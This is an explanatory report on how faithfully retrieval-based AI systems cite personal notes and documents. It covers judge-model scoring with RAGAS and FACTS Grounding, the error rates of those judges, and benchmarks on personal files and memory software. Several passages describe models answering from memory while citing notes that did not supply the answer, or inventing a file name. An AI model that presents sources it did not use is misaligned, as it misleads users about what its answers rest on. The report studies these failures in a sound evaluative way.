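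Abbas and colleagues say this is inherent to the problem, because a model that answers from memory picks a passage that agrees with its answer. This is a good explanation for ordinary answers, where the passage may fully support a claim that the model didn't take from it. But it doesn't explain the failure in their test, where they had removed the original figure from every passage, so a careful reader comparing 1037 with 1866 would have seen the mismatch. The checking models missed it, which suggests that they were also weak at comparing figures.

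Comparing the model's word probabilities with and without the passages worked better, but not well enough to use. At best, 45% of the claims this method flagged came from memory. It mostly detected facts that the model could have produced from memory, whether or not it did.

### Private facts and notes on public subjects

The tests used small open models and facts from Wikipedia, but one result helps show what might carry over to personal notes. Abbas and colleagues asked the 7-billion-parameter model the same questions without any passages, to see which figures it could produce from memory. In the main test, 13.2% of its claims came from memory when it could produce the figure this way, compared with 2.9% when it could not.

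The rate should be even lower for a private figure such as 520. A model may have some trace of a public date that it fails to produce when asked, but it would have no trace of Marek's price. If the model adds a two-year warranty from general knowledge and cites a note about Marek, the citation is incorrect as well as unfaithful, and the user can find the error by reading the note.

Notes on public subjects are more like the test. Suppose a student's lecture notes date the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1040, and the model answers "1037" and cites the notes. 1037 may be the better date, but the student asked what was in the notes, and the answer hides that the lecture and the textbook disagree. If the notes also give 1037, the student can't tell by reading them whether the model used them. A model's memory can also be out of date, so the model may replace a newer, correct figure in the notes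 with an old one.

The experiments with added phrases concern how a model chooses between passages, so they may apply even to private facts. If a user saves a model's summary of the calls with Marek, the summary and Note B may both contain "520", and the model might cite the summary even though the price came from the note. The citation would be correct, but it would lead the user to a copy that might have its own errors.

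The rates for the much larger models in commercial products are harder to predict. Memory claims became more common with size among the Qwen models, but Llama had a higher rate than a Qwen model almost twice its size, so training matters too. Larger models store more public facts, and may also be better at reporting a conflict between those facts and the notes.

### Working links to relevant pages

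You also can't count on citations being correct, even with strong models. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as web research agents, which search many pages and write a report with citations. Software extracted each claim with its link and opened the page. A judge model then decided whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's details. The researchers call this last step a fact check, but it measures whether the cited page supports the claim, not whether the claim is true.

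| Model | Links that worked | Relevant pages | Passed the fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The fact-check scores of all 14 models lie between those of OSS-120B and Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.4 had the most reliable links of the models in the table, but fewer than half of its claims passed the fact check. A working link to a page on the right subject is therefore weak evidence for a claim. In a note-taking product, almost every link will work, and a search for "valve" will return notes about valves. Note D would pass the first two checks as a citation for "You agreed to pay 520 for the valve" but fail the third.

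More searching made the citations worse. As Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's fact-check score fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 57.9%. The share of relevant pages stayed above 92% for both. They suggest that models mix up facts when they have to combine many sources, though they did not test this separately.

The scoring may make the models look worse than they are. When several sentences had no citation, the software applied the next citation to all of them, even if it was meant only for the last. A claim also failed if the judge model's verdict was uncertain. The judge model read only the first 5,000 characters of each page when scoring relevance. If the same limit applied to the fact check, it would have missed support further down. The test did not cover private document collections, where sources are fewer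 and often shorter, so the percentages don't transfer directly to personal notes.

### Is support enough?

If Notes A and B show that the user agreed to pay 520 for the valve, they support that claim however the model produced it, so a user might think citation faithfulness doesn't matter. In *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models*, Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) distinguish corroborative sources, which support a claim, from contributive sources, which influenced the model to make it. They focus on training data as the contributive source, but the distinction also applies to notes. They say that users need corroborative sources to check whether an output is correct, and contributive sources to explain why the model produced it.

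The objection is right for claims that the user checks in full. Marek's invoice would confirm the price even if the model had never seen it, so Abbas and colleagues go too far when they argue that a passage cannot confirm a claim it did not produce. Wallat and colleagues base their case for faithfulness largely on law and medicine, where sources are complex and a reader may struggle to judge whether they support a claim. People can usually judge this much more easily with their own short notes.

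Faithfulness matters more for the claims that a user doesn't check. Suppose an answer about a trip contains 20 claims, and the user checks five and finds that the notes support them. If the model took all 20 from the notes, those five are some evidence that the rest are sound. But if it wrote the answer from memory and then looked for matching notes, the five may be well-known facts about Lisbon, and their accuracy gives little reason to trust what it wrote about the user's hotel booking.

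Where an answer came from also matters when the notes change. If a user corrects a figure in a clipped article, a model that relies on the article will give the new figure, but one that relies on memory may keep giving the old one. Worledge and colleagues point out that supporting sources alone do little to help correct a model's behavior, because they don't show why it gave the wrong answer.

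## How are relevance and grounding scored, and how reliable are the scores?

Developers can't read every answer to see how often a product's answers go beyond the notes, so they usually grade them with software. A common method uses a second language model, called a judge model, to break each answer into claims and check them against the retrieved passages.

### How RAGAS scores an answer

RAGAS is a widely used open-source set of measures for RAG systems, designed to work without reference answers (Es, James and colleagues, 2023, *Ragas*). This suits personal notes, because nobody has prepared correct answers to the questions their owner will ask.

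The judge model first rewrites each sentence of the answer as one or more short claims. It then receives the claims together with the retrieved passages and decides, with a brief explanation, whether the passages support each claim. The support score, which RAGAS calls "faithfulness", is

support score = |*V*| / |*S*|,

where |*S*| is the number of claims in the answer and |*V*| is the number that the judge model found supported.

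Suppose the search returns Notes A and B, and the model answers, "Marek quoted 480 for the boiler valve on 3 March. You spoke to him again on 17 March and agreed to pay 550."

| Claim | Supported? |
|---|---|
| Marek quoted a price for the boiler valve on 3 March | Yes, by Note A |
| The quote was 480 | Yes, by Note A |
| You spoke to Marek again on 17 March | Yes, by Note B |
| You accepted a new price | Yes, by Note B |
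| The new price was 550 | No, Note B records 520 |

The support score is 4/5, or 0.8, but the one unsupported claim is the sum the user asked for. An answer that gave the right sum and wrongly added "including tax" could also score 0.8. The formula weights every claim equally, so you can't tell from a high score whether the claim you need is supported.

The score also depends on how finely the software splits the answer into claims. Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* describes a service that also returns a support score from 0 to 1. One of its examples is "Google was founded by Larry Page and Sergey Brin in 1975". The founders are right but the date is wrong, so the service counts the whole claim as ungrounded. A judge model that checked the founders and the date separately would find half of the sentence supported, even if it agreed with the service on both facts.

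To measure answer relevance, the judge model reads only the answer and writes *n* questions that it might be answering. The software then compares the embedding of each generated question *q*ᵢ with that of the user's question *q*:

answer relevance = (cos(*q*, *q*₁) + cos(*q*, *q*₂) + … + cos(*q*, *q*ₙ)) / *n*.

Three generated questions with similarities of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85 would give a score of 0.90. The score doesn't measure whether the answer is correct. "You agreed to pay 550" and "You agreed to pay 520" both suggest the question "How much did you agree to pay?", so they would score about the same.

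Es and colleagues scored the retrieved passages by context relevance, the number of sentences the judge model picks out as useful divided by the total number of sentences. Notes A and B have three sentences between them. If the search also returned a 37-sentence article, context relevance would be at most 3/40, or 0.075, even though the model had everything it needed.

The RAGAS software now also offers context precision, which depends on the order of the passages. For the first *K* passages,

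context precision = (*P*₁*v*₁ + *P*₂*v*₂ + … + *P*ₖ*v*ₖ) / *R*, with *k* = *K* in the last term.

Here *v*ᵢ is 1 if the passage in position *i* is relevant and 0 if it isn't, *P*ᵢ is the share of the first *i* passages that are relevant, and *R* is the number of relevant passages among the *K*. If the search returns Notes A, D and B in that order, context precision is (1 + 0 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83. If it returns only Notes A and D, context precision is (1 + 0)/1 = 1. Missing Note B, which has the agreed price, raises the score because *R* counts only the relevant passages that the search returned.

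Another RAGAS measure, context recall, can detect the missing note. It checks whether the passages support a reference answer, so the tester has to know the right answer already.

### How closely RAGAS matches human judgment

Es and colleagues tested their RAGAS measures on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. For each measure, two people chose the better of two answers or two sets of passages, and the researchers counted how often RAGAS gave that choice the higher score. RAGAS agreed with the people in 95% of comparisons for support, 78% for answer relevance and 70% for context relevance. When the researchers asked ChatGPT for a score from 0 to 10 instead, agreement was 72%, 52% and 63% for the same three measures, so splitting the answer into claims, as RAGAS does, helped a lot with support.

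The support comparison was fairly easy, though, because one answer came from a model that was given the page and the other from a model that wasn't. Telling those answers apart is much easier than finding one wrong price in an answer that otherwise follows the notes.

*ragR* (2026), which presents a version of RAGAS for the R programming language, compares the scores with the judgments of two people on three document collections. The two people agreed closely with each other, and the judge model's scores generally agreed with theirs. The larger differences were in context precision and in identifying unsupported statements, the task that matters most for finding hallucinations.

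### FACTS Grounding: one bad claim fails the answer

FACTS Grounding, a public test from Google, has a stricter rule. Every prompt instructs the model to rely only on the document supplied with it. Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, collected 1,719 requests written by people, each with a document from a field such as finance, medicine or law. The documents average 2,500 tokens (words or parts of words) and run to 32,000, or roughly 24,000 English words.

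Judge models first check whether the response meets the request. If a model is asked why a company's revenue fell and says only that the company "faced challenges", the test counts the response as a failure because it tells the user almost nothing, even though the document supports it. The judge models also check whether the document supports every claim that needs support, and a single ungrounded claim fails the whole response. The answer about Marek with a support score of 0.8 would therefore get no credit.

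Models may favour their own writing when they grade it, so the first version averaged the scores of three judge models: Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The scores also depended heavily on the wording of the grading prompt. On responses that people had already labelled, GPT-4o passed 98% of the ungrounded ones with one prompt and 18% with another, but the stricter prompt also made it fail 39% of the grounded ones. Jacovi and colleagues chose a prompt in between, with which GPT-4o passed 32% of the ungrounded responses and failed 17% of the grounded ones.

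Version 2, which Google DeepMind (2025) announced that December, kept the same requests and documents. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, replaced the three judge models with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and revised the grading prompt. They tested old and new judge models on 320 responses that people had rated. Their published rates imply these counts:

| Judge model | Used in | Ungrounded responses passed, of 68 | Grounded responses failed, of 252 | Verdicts that matched people's |
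|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Version 1 | 58 (85%) | 3 (1%) | 80.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Version 1 | 49 (72%) | 54 (21%) | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | Version 1 | 48 (71%) | 29 (12%) | 75.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Version 2 | 35 (51%) | 42 (17%) | 75.9% |
| GPT-5 | Version 2 | 22 (32%) | 69 (27%) | 71.6% |

The new judge models catch many more ungrounded responses, but Gemini 2.5 Flash still misses about half of them. The last column, which shows how often each judge model agrees with people, is a poor guide to how good the judge is. Because most of the responses are grounded, a program that marked every response as grounded would agree with people 78.8% of the time, more often than either new judge model. Cheng and colleagues therefore chose the judge models with a measure that gives equal weight to grounded and ungrounded responses.

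Errors in opposite directions partly cancel in an average. People rated 79% of the 320 responses as grounded, while Gemini 2.5 Flash rated 77% as grounded and GPT-5 64%, an average of 70% for the two judge models. So the leaderboard is more reliable for estimating how often a model's responses are grounded than for telling whether a particular response is.

In the December 2025 results, Gemini 2.5 Pro led the 15 models with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash at 69.9% and GPT-5 at 69.6%. Gemini 3 Pro scored 69.0% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 62.1%. Newer models did not always do better, and GPT-5.1 scored only 50.0%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 may have earned their places, but they also served as the judges, so half of each one's score came from its own judgments. By March 2026, GPT-5.2 led with 76.17%, according to Doroshenko (2026) in *AI Benchmark Digest*. That is the newest published version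 2 result found for this report, and many products now use later models.

Scores from the two versions are not comparable. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding*, which collects scores published by the models' makers, lists a preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro at 87.8%, while the final model scored 74.2% under version 2. Most of the drop probably came from the stricter judges, though the preview may also have differed a little from the final model.

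A FACTS Grounding score of 76% means that about a quarter of the responses either contained at least one claim that the judge models rejected or failed to meet the request. It doesn't mean that 24% of claims are ungrounded. The benchmark also gives the model the right document every time, so the scores don't measure search.

### A grader that works on one collection can fail on another

Running a judge model on every answer takes a lot of compute. Lighter scorers compare words or embeddings, or use a small model trained to decide whether one text follows from another. *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein, 2026) tested whether one of these lighter scorers, chosen on one collection, can be trusted on another.

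The researchers ran eight scorers on 1,610 AttributionBench examples, drawn from four sources, in which people had labelled whether the cited evidence supports a sentence from a model's answer. They added 2,150 examples from a separate collection, HAGRID. For each scorer, they measured the chance that a random supported sentence scores higher than a random unsupported one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect scorer would get 1.

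| Source of the examples | Word overlap | BERTScore (compares word embeddings) | General inference model | MiniCheck (built to check support) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttributedQA, short claims | 0.634 | 0.692 | 0.904 | 0.884 |
| LFQA, long answers | 0.802 | 0.909 | 0.531 | 0.852 |
| Stanford-GenSearch | 0.818 | 0.838 | 0.822 | 0.783 |
| ExpertQA | 0.539 | 0.569 | 0.565 | 0.577 |
| HAGRID, long answers | 0.752 | 0.793 | 0.800 | 0.791 |

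The general inference model was the best of the eight scorers on AttributedQA but hardly better than guessing on LFQA, where even counting shared words worked much better. None of the eight passed the test, which required a scorer's result to be within the best scorer's 95% interval on all four AttributionBench sources.

The model that failed on LFQA did best on HAGRID, whose answers are also long, so long answers alone don't explain the failure. Long evidence may be the problem, since LFQA's passages average about 320 words and HAGRID's evidence is short quotations. But doubling the amount of text the model could read made no difference, and Ding and colleagues could not isolate the cause.

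Choosing the scorer with the best average doesn't solve the problem either. When the researchers picked the best scorer on three sources and used it on the fourth, it fell short of that source's best scorer by 0.172 on average. MiniCheck, used on every source, fell short by only 0.044. They recommend labelling a sample from the target collection by hand and testing the scorers on it. None of their sources contains personal notes, so developers of note-taking products can't use any row of the table to predict how well a scorer will work on their users' notes.

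A large judge model, Claude Opus 4.8, was more consistent across the four sources, scoring between 0.73 and 0.92, and did not fail on LFQA. But it cost about 100 times as much, could change its verdict when run again, and returned no usable score for 72 of 480 examples.

Averaging judge models' verdicts, as FACTS Grounding does, won't remove a mistake the models share. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 each labelled 160 of the examples. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.83 with each other but only about 0.47 with people. The people's labels may also account for part of this gap. On ExpertQA, none of the eight scorers did better than 0.618, and Ding and colleagues describe ExpertQA as underspecified.

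### Was GPT-5.5 at fault, or the score?

A competition entry from July 2026 shows how hard a low score can be to interpret. LongEval gave each team scientific questions with ten papers per question, some of them irrelevant. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (Michaels and Johnson, 2026) describes one team's four systems. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 each received the full text of all ten papers. The other two systems used a smaller model, Gemma 4 31B, which received only the passages that a search selected from the papers. One of these two also had steps that removed weak passages and unsupported citations.

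The organisers compared the answers with hidden reference answers. Michaels and Johnson also ran RAGAS on 47 questions, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the judge model. They calculated the support score twice, first against all ten papers and then against only the papers the answer cited.

| System | Word overlap with reference answer | Cited papers that were relevant | Claims supported by the ten papers | Claims supported by the cited papers | Answer relevance |
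|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.188 | 0.904 | 0.559 | 0.417 | 0.756 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.169 | 1.000 | 0.553 | 0.528 | 0.646 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.132 | 0.766 | 0.741 | 0.741 | 0.531 |
| Gemma 4 31B with added steps | 0.126 | 0.692 | 0.784 | 0.758 | 0.476 |

GPT-5.5 scored highest on the official measures of similarity to the reference answers, but Claude Opus 4.7 cited relevant papers more consistently and covered more of the expected points. According to the judge model, the papers GPT-5.5 cited supported only about 42% of its claims. A relevance score of 0.904 is compatible with this support score of 0.417 because a relevant paper may not support the claim that cites it.

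Michaels and Johnson conclude that the two large models answered mostly from memory. They also read some of GPT-5.5's output and found that its details typically did not rely on the papers. But a low support score can't show where a claim came from. A claim could also score low because the model misread a paper or drew too strong a conclusion from it. Abbas and colleagues altered facts in their Wikipedia passages to see whether the answers changed, but Michaels and Johnson did not do this with the papers.

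The scores may also be inaccurate, because Michaels and Johnson used a single judge model and did not compare its verdicts with people's. They asked for a synthesis of the papers, so a sound claim might rest on passages from several papers, and a judge model could easily miss that support. Gemma worked from short passages and may have stayed closer to their wording, which would make its claims easier to match to the source. The judge model also comes from the same company as Claude Opus 4.7, so it may have favoured that model's writing over GPT-5.5's.

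GPT-5.5 probably did cite the wrong papers for some claims. The best evidence is that its score fell from 0.559 when its claims were checked against all ten papers to 0.417 when they were checked against only the papers it cited. The judge model and the answers were the same both times, so for about one claim in seven, the judge model found support somewhere in the ten papers but not in the cited ones. Plain Gemma had no such gap. It is much less certain that more than half of GPT-5.5's claims lacked support in the papers it cited, and a person would have to read a sample of the rejected claims to find out.

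An answer could also be true even if the papers didn't support it. GPT-5.5's answers were closer to the reference answers than Gemma's, which suggests that some of the unsupported material was correct. GPT-5.5's answers might therefore be better for learning about the science, but not for learning what these ten papers found.

Answer relevance favoured GPT-5.5 for another reason. Michaels and Johnson note that this measure systematically penalises abstention, because the judge model can reconstruct little of the question from a reply such as "The papers do not answer this". Gemma with the added steps abstained when its passages lacked the answer, and it had the lowest answer relevance of the four. A developer who chose a system by this measure would favour those that abstain less, even where abstaining was right.

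### Why most flagged claims may be fine

Even an accurate checker raises many false alarms when most claims are supported. Suppose a system makes 1,000 claims, of which 50 are unsupported, and a checker is right 90% of the time on both supported and unsupported claims. It would correctly flag 45 unsupported claims and wrongly flag 95 supported ones.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
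| Unsupported claims | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Supported claims | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

The checker flags 140 claims, but only 45 of them (32%) are unsupported. A user who finds that about two in three warnings are false may soon stop taking them seriously. The claims that pass are much safer to rely on than before, since only 5 of those 860 are unsupported (0.6%), compared with 5% of all claims before the check.

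In general, if a share *u* of claims is unsupported, and the checker flags a share *s* of the unsupported claims and a share *f* of the supported ones, the share of flagged claims that are really unsupported is

*us* / (*us* + (1 − *u*)*f*).

A checker's flags become less reliable as the system it checks makes fewer unsupported claims. If the checker flags 90% of unsupported claims (*s* = 0.9) and 10% of supported ones (*f* = 0.1), then 69% of the claims it flags are actually unsupported when one claim in five is unsupported, but only 8% are when one in a hundred is.

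The judge models in FACTS Grounding are less accurate than this invented checker. On the 320 rated responses, GPT-5 flagged 46 of the 68 ungrounded responses as ungrounded, but also 69 of the 252 grounded ones. At those rates, if 50 of 1,000 responses were ungrounded, it would flag about 294, of which only 34 (12%) would be ungrounded, and it would miss the other 16 ungrounded responses. GPT-5 was judging whole responses, which are harder to judge than single claims, so a claim-by-claim check may be more accurate.

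False alarms also distort a system's overall score. The invented checker passes 860 of the 1,000 claims, so it gives a support score of 0.86 when the true figure is 0.95. A developer who knows the checker's error rates can correct for this:

*u* = (share flagged − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.14 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10) = 0.05.

The correction needs values of *s* and *f* from hand-labelled claims of the same kind, because error rates from one collection may be badly wrong for another. The correction estimates only the total number of bad claims and can't identify which of the 140 flagged claims are bad.

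The same problem affects comparisons between products. Suppose that 5% of one product's claims and 10% of another's are unsupported. The checker scores them 0.86 and 0.82, which ranks them correctly. But if the first product rewords the notes more freely and the checker wrongly flags 20% of its supported claims instead of 10%, its score falls to 0.765 and the worse product ranks higher.

### What the scores leave out

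The judge model sees only the retrieved passages and assumes they are true. The answer "You agreed to pay 520 for the valve" would therefore get a perfect support score even if the search had missed a later note with a lower price, or if the user had misheard Marek when writing the note. Measuring recall can reveal the missed note if someone has labelled the relevant notes, but it can't show that a note is wrong. Google Cloud's documentation calls the supplied texts "facts", but the support score it describes measures only how well an answer agrees with them.

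## How well do systems answer questions over personal files and records?

Most of the tests described so far used public documents. The study of NotebookLM used news articles and legal documents, and the August comparison of commercial products used web pages. Tests on personal material are rarer because few people will publish their emails and notes. Researchers have had to disguise real files, reuse emails that a regulator released, or invent people and their records.

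### Three people's files

For *HippoCamp*, Yang, Tian and colleagues (2026) created three composite users from real people's files. They interviewed more than 100 people, chose those with large and varied collections, and merged several people's files into each user. Bei is a student who makes videos, Adam works in law, and Victoria is a financial analyst. The three collections contain over 2,000 files in total, including PDFs, emails, calendars, photos, recordings and notes. The researchers disguised names and other identifying details. They also added some public legal and financial documents for Adam and Victoria, because people rarely keep confidential work documents on their own devices.

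The test has 581 questions. Most ask for a fact, such as which class some notes on a mathematical problem came from. The rest, about 60 judging by the published percentages, ask about the user's habits, preferences or plans. GPT-4o judged each answer by comparing it with a reference answer. The last column of the table shows how closely the files a system returned matched the files needed to answer the question, where 100 is a perfect match.

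| System | Factual questions correct | Habit and preference questions correct | File match on factual questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAG | 30.2% | 26.7% | 30.0 |
| Search-R1, which alternates searching and reasoning | 25.3% | 5.0% | 41.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, searching repeatedly | 38.7% | 20.0% | 26.5 |
| GPT-5.2 with a command line | 48.2% | 30.0% | 24.6 |
| ChatGPT's agent mode | 62.8% | 48.3% | 35.3 |

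ChatGPT's agent mode did best by opening folders and reading files repeatedly, which let it recover from a bad first search. It often needed 10 to 15 minutes per question. It frequently gave incomplete answers or left out file references, and the researchers had to run it again. Someone who asked each question only once might get worse results.

The overall scores are plain averages of the three users' scores, which differ widely. On factual questions, agent mode scored 90.3% on Adam's files, 67.0% on Victoria's and 31.2% on Bei's. About two-thirds of Bei's files are images, videos or audio, while 80% of Adam's are documents. But file type can't fully explain the differences, because 84% of Victoria's files are documents and she still scored lower than Adam. Yang and colleagues suggest that scores depend on how clearly the files show people's roles. Adam's legal papers identify the people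 involved, whereas Bei's informal files mention many people without explaining who they are.

With only three users, the test can't separate these causes. Notes like the ones about Marek and Ana are text, like Adam's files, but they are as informal as Bei's, so neither score is a good predictor of how well a system would answer questions from them.

### Four wrong answers about one person's health

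One question was "What do I usually do each week for my health?" The evidence was spread across calendar entries, running logs, photos, voice memos, notes and emails, and four systems failed in different ways.

- Standard RAG retrieved unrelated financial reports, including one from Walmart, and concluded that the files contained no relevant evidence. The reports probably matched because they mention health.
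- Search-R1 gave general health advice, although the user's files contained relevant records.
- GPT-5.2 named a file called "Health_Journal_2024_Q4.txt", which did not exist, and then said it could not open it.
- ChatGPT's agent mode found real health records but gave a pet's routine as the user's.

Software can prevent the invented file more easily than the other errors, by checking that a file exists before showing its name. The pet's routine would pass that check because it comes from a real record about health. A user would notice the mistake only if they read the record or knew that they don't take worming tablets. Standard RAG's reply may do more harm than either of these errors, because a user who believes it will stop looking.

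Yang and colleagues conclude that most errors arise after the search, when a system has to interpret the files and work out who they are about. The pet example fits this conclusion, but the financial reports do not. The paper's breakdown of scores by skill is also hard to use, because the headings for the two kinds of question appear to be swapped. Search-R1's score of 5.0% is listed under habits and preferences in the main results but under facts in the breakdown.

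### Do correct answers with the wrong files come from model memory?

GPT-5.2 answered 48.2% of the factual questions correctly, but its file match was only 24.6. Yang and colleagues suggest that it took some correct answers from model memory instead of the files. The way they calculate the match gives reason to doubt this. The score, called F1, combines precision *P* and recall *R*, both counted in files:

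F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Suppose a question needs one file, and an agent returns that file and nine others. Precision is 0.1 and recall is 1, so F1 is 0.2/1.1 = 0.18, or 18 out of 100. The score is low even though the agent found the right file and may have answered from it. This could happen often, because 354 of the 581 questions need only one file.

An agent can also find the right fact in a file that isn't on the question's reference list, which contains only the smallest set of files needed to answer it. This can happen because the researchers chose contributors whose important personal facts appeared in at least two places. If an email and a calendar entry both give the date of an appointment, and only the email is on the list, an agent that reads the calendar gets a match of zero even though its answer is grounded. Similarly, in *GroupMemBench* (2026), a test on group conversations,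 systems sometimes answered correctly without retrieving the message that contained the answer, usually by combining other stored messages.

A model might answer some of Victoria's questions partly from its training, such as what drove Walmart's revenue growth, but it is unlikely to know from training which class Bei took. Removing the relevant material and asking again is a better test of whether an answer came from training. *DolphinBench* (2026), which tests assistants that carry out tasks using a person's history, runs agents with and without the relevant history for every task.

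### Results with newer models

The models in HippoCamp date from 2025. *MYPCBENCH* (Jang, Jang and colleagues, June 2026) tested newer ones on a simulated computer belonging to Michael Scott, the office manager in the American sitcom *The Office*. His records include 2,398 emails, 679 calendar events and 1,812 bank transactions, spread over 17 imitation web services. A trip leaves matching records in several of these services, such as a booking, a bank charge and a calendar entry. The researchers also planted contradictions to see whether agents read all the sources.

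The 184 tasks are adapted from requests people made in an online community for OpenClaw, a personal assistant. Most require an action, such as sending a friend money, but 13 ask for a single fact and 11 ask about a habit, such as how much Michael usually tips on food deliveries. Each task has 3 to 13 requirements, and a judge model checks the agent's actions and screenshots against each one. An agent fully solves a task only if it meets every requirement.

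Claude Opus 4.6 fully solved 55.4% of the tasks and GPT-5.5 solved 29.3%. Opus fully solved 82% of the tasks about habits and 54% of those about single facts, the reverse of the pattern in HippoCamp. One likely reason is that an agent can work out an average tip from a list of orders, but has to piece together many of HippoCamp's habits from photos and voice memos. The difference is also based on only 24 tasks, with Opus solving about nine of the 11 on habits and seven of the 13 on single facts.

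An agent can fail one of these tasks and still give the right answer. The two Claude models sometimes read the data through the command line without opening the required program. Opus fully solved only 54% of single-fact tasks but earned 83.8% of the available credit on them.

Of the 884 failures that Jang and colleagues classified across six models, only 31 came from inventing personal details. In 354 the model stopped too early, and in 323 it skipped a program that the task needed. An agent that stops at Marek's quote of 480 makes the same sort of mistake. Opus fully solved 66% of tasks that involved one program but only 36% of those that involved seven or more.

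Michael Scott is an odd choice for a test of private records, because models have probably read a lot about him. The researchers based many of his records on the series, so a model could guess some details about his friends and routines, though not his bank balance.

Overall results were similar on real workplace documents. *AGORA* (2026) contains 362 questions about 9,664 documents from eight professional fields, and agents must find the files and often calculate something from them. The best of eight models answered 59.4% correctly. Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the best current systems would probably score higher.

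### Real emails with generated questions

Real correspondence is messier than text written for a fictional character. *EnronQA* (Ryan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) uses emails from the energy company Enron that a US regulator made public in 2003 during an investigation. The test has 528,304 questions about 103,638 emails in 150 people's inboxes.

A language model wrote the questions, and other steps filtered them. The researchers kept a question only if it met four conditions:

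1. A model could pick out the right email from ten similar ones.
2. Two different models gave the same answer after reading the email.
3. Neither model could give that answer without the email.
4. A judge model rated the question as high quality.

In EnronQA, each reference answer is the one a model gave after reading the email. Without retrieval, systems scored below 5%, whereas models can score above 60% from memory alone on some popular tests built from public documents. The score is low partly because EnronQA excludes questions that two models could answer without help. It still shows that systems need the emails to score well, which makes EnronQA a better test of search than a set of questions about Wikipedia.

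Ryan and colleagues also trained models to memorise facts from the emails. This worked about as well as putting all the facts in the prompt, but retrieving only the relevant facts worked better than either.

The filters make the collection tidier than most personal notes. They removed duplicates and most emails shorter than 50 words, so they would have removed Note B, which has ten words. The first condition also favours precise questions. Someone who half-remembers a conversation may ask "What did she say yesterday?", which could match any of ten similar emails. Each question concerns a single email, so the test doesn't measure whether a system can connect two messages, as the valve question requires.

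### Missing facts and mistaken identity

Tests of memory software often include questions without an answer, which HippoCamp and EnronQA do not. Memory software saves facts from a person's chats with an assistant and retrieves them in later chats, so it works much like a collection of notes that a model wrote.

LongMemEval, which Di Wu and colleagues published in 2025, has 500 questions about long chat histories. They cover single facts, facts spread over several chats, the timing of events, facts that have changed, and things the user never mentioned. A judge model compares each reply with a reference answer. *Less Context, More Accuracy* (2026) reproduces the grading rules. A reply fails if it gives only part of the required information, but a count of days can be off by one. In the version in *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026), a reply to an unanswerable question passes if it says the information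 is missing, even if it also offers related information, so "Your notes mention Marek's price but not the warranty" would pass.

*Less Context, More Accuracy* reports that, under these grading rules, a small selection of retrieved memories produced better answers than the full history. Banerjee and colleagues found the opposite with news articles and research papers. The grading rules cover only the answer, so a correct reply with a wrong citation would pass.

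In *HaluMem*, Chen, Niu and colleagues (2026) separate wrong answers from missing ones. They invented 20 users, generated long chats for them, and wrote 3,467 questions. Of these, 828 ask for details that the chats never mention and 769 contain a false premise, so nearly half the test checks whether a system avoids making something up. GPT-4o both wrote the answers, using the memories that each product retrieved, and graded them.

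| Memory software | Correct | Wrong or invented | Left unanswered | Correct with longer histories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% | 64.4% |
| Zep | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% | 50.2% |
| Mem0, graph version | 54.7% | 19.3% | 26.1% | 32.4% |
| Supermemory | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% | 53.8% |
| Mem0 | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% | 28.1% |
| Memobase | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% | 33.6% |

For the last column, the researchers padded each history with unrelated conversation until it was about six times as long. The two versions of Mem0 then saved far fewer of the user's facts, and their accuracy fell sharply.

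All the products did relatively well on questions with missing facts or false premises, and worse on questions that needed several facts or the latest version of a fact. But a high score on missing facts doesn't always show that a product is good at detecting them. A product that saved nothing might correctly abstain on all 828 of those questions, because it would have no misleading memories to retrieve.

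Chen and colleagues also examined what the products saved. In some chats, the assistant mentions a false detail that the user never confirms. MemOS ignored only 45% of these details and stored the rest as facts about the user. Memobase ignored 81%, but it saved only 15% of the facts it should have saved. A later answer based on a stored false detail would be grounded but false. Several of the researchers helped develop MemOS, which ranked first, but they released their data and code.

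In *MemFail*, Garg, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a system attributes one person's details to another. They stored 100 short descriptions of invented people, then asked 300 questions, about half of which concerned someone who wasn't in the description. For example, one description says that Yuki Tanaka avoids shellfish because it gives her hives. When asked "Does Noah Brooks eat shellfish?", the system should reply that it has no information about Noah Brooks.

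All four memory products in the test did well on these questions. But retrieving more memories brought in more descriptions of other people, and the answering model sometimes wrote that it didn't remember the person, then answered from someone else's habits. A user who asked what they paid for their own boiler service might similarly read "Your notes don't record this, but the service cost 90", when 90 is what Ana paid. Garg and colleagues attribute this error to the model that writes the answer, not the memory software.

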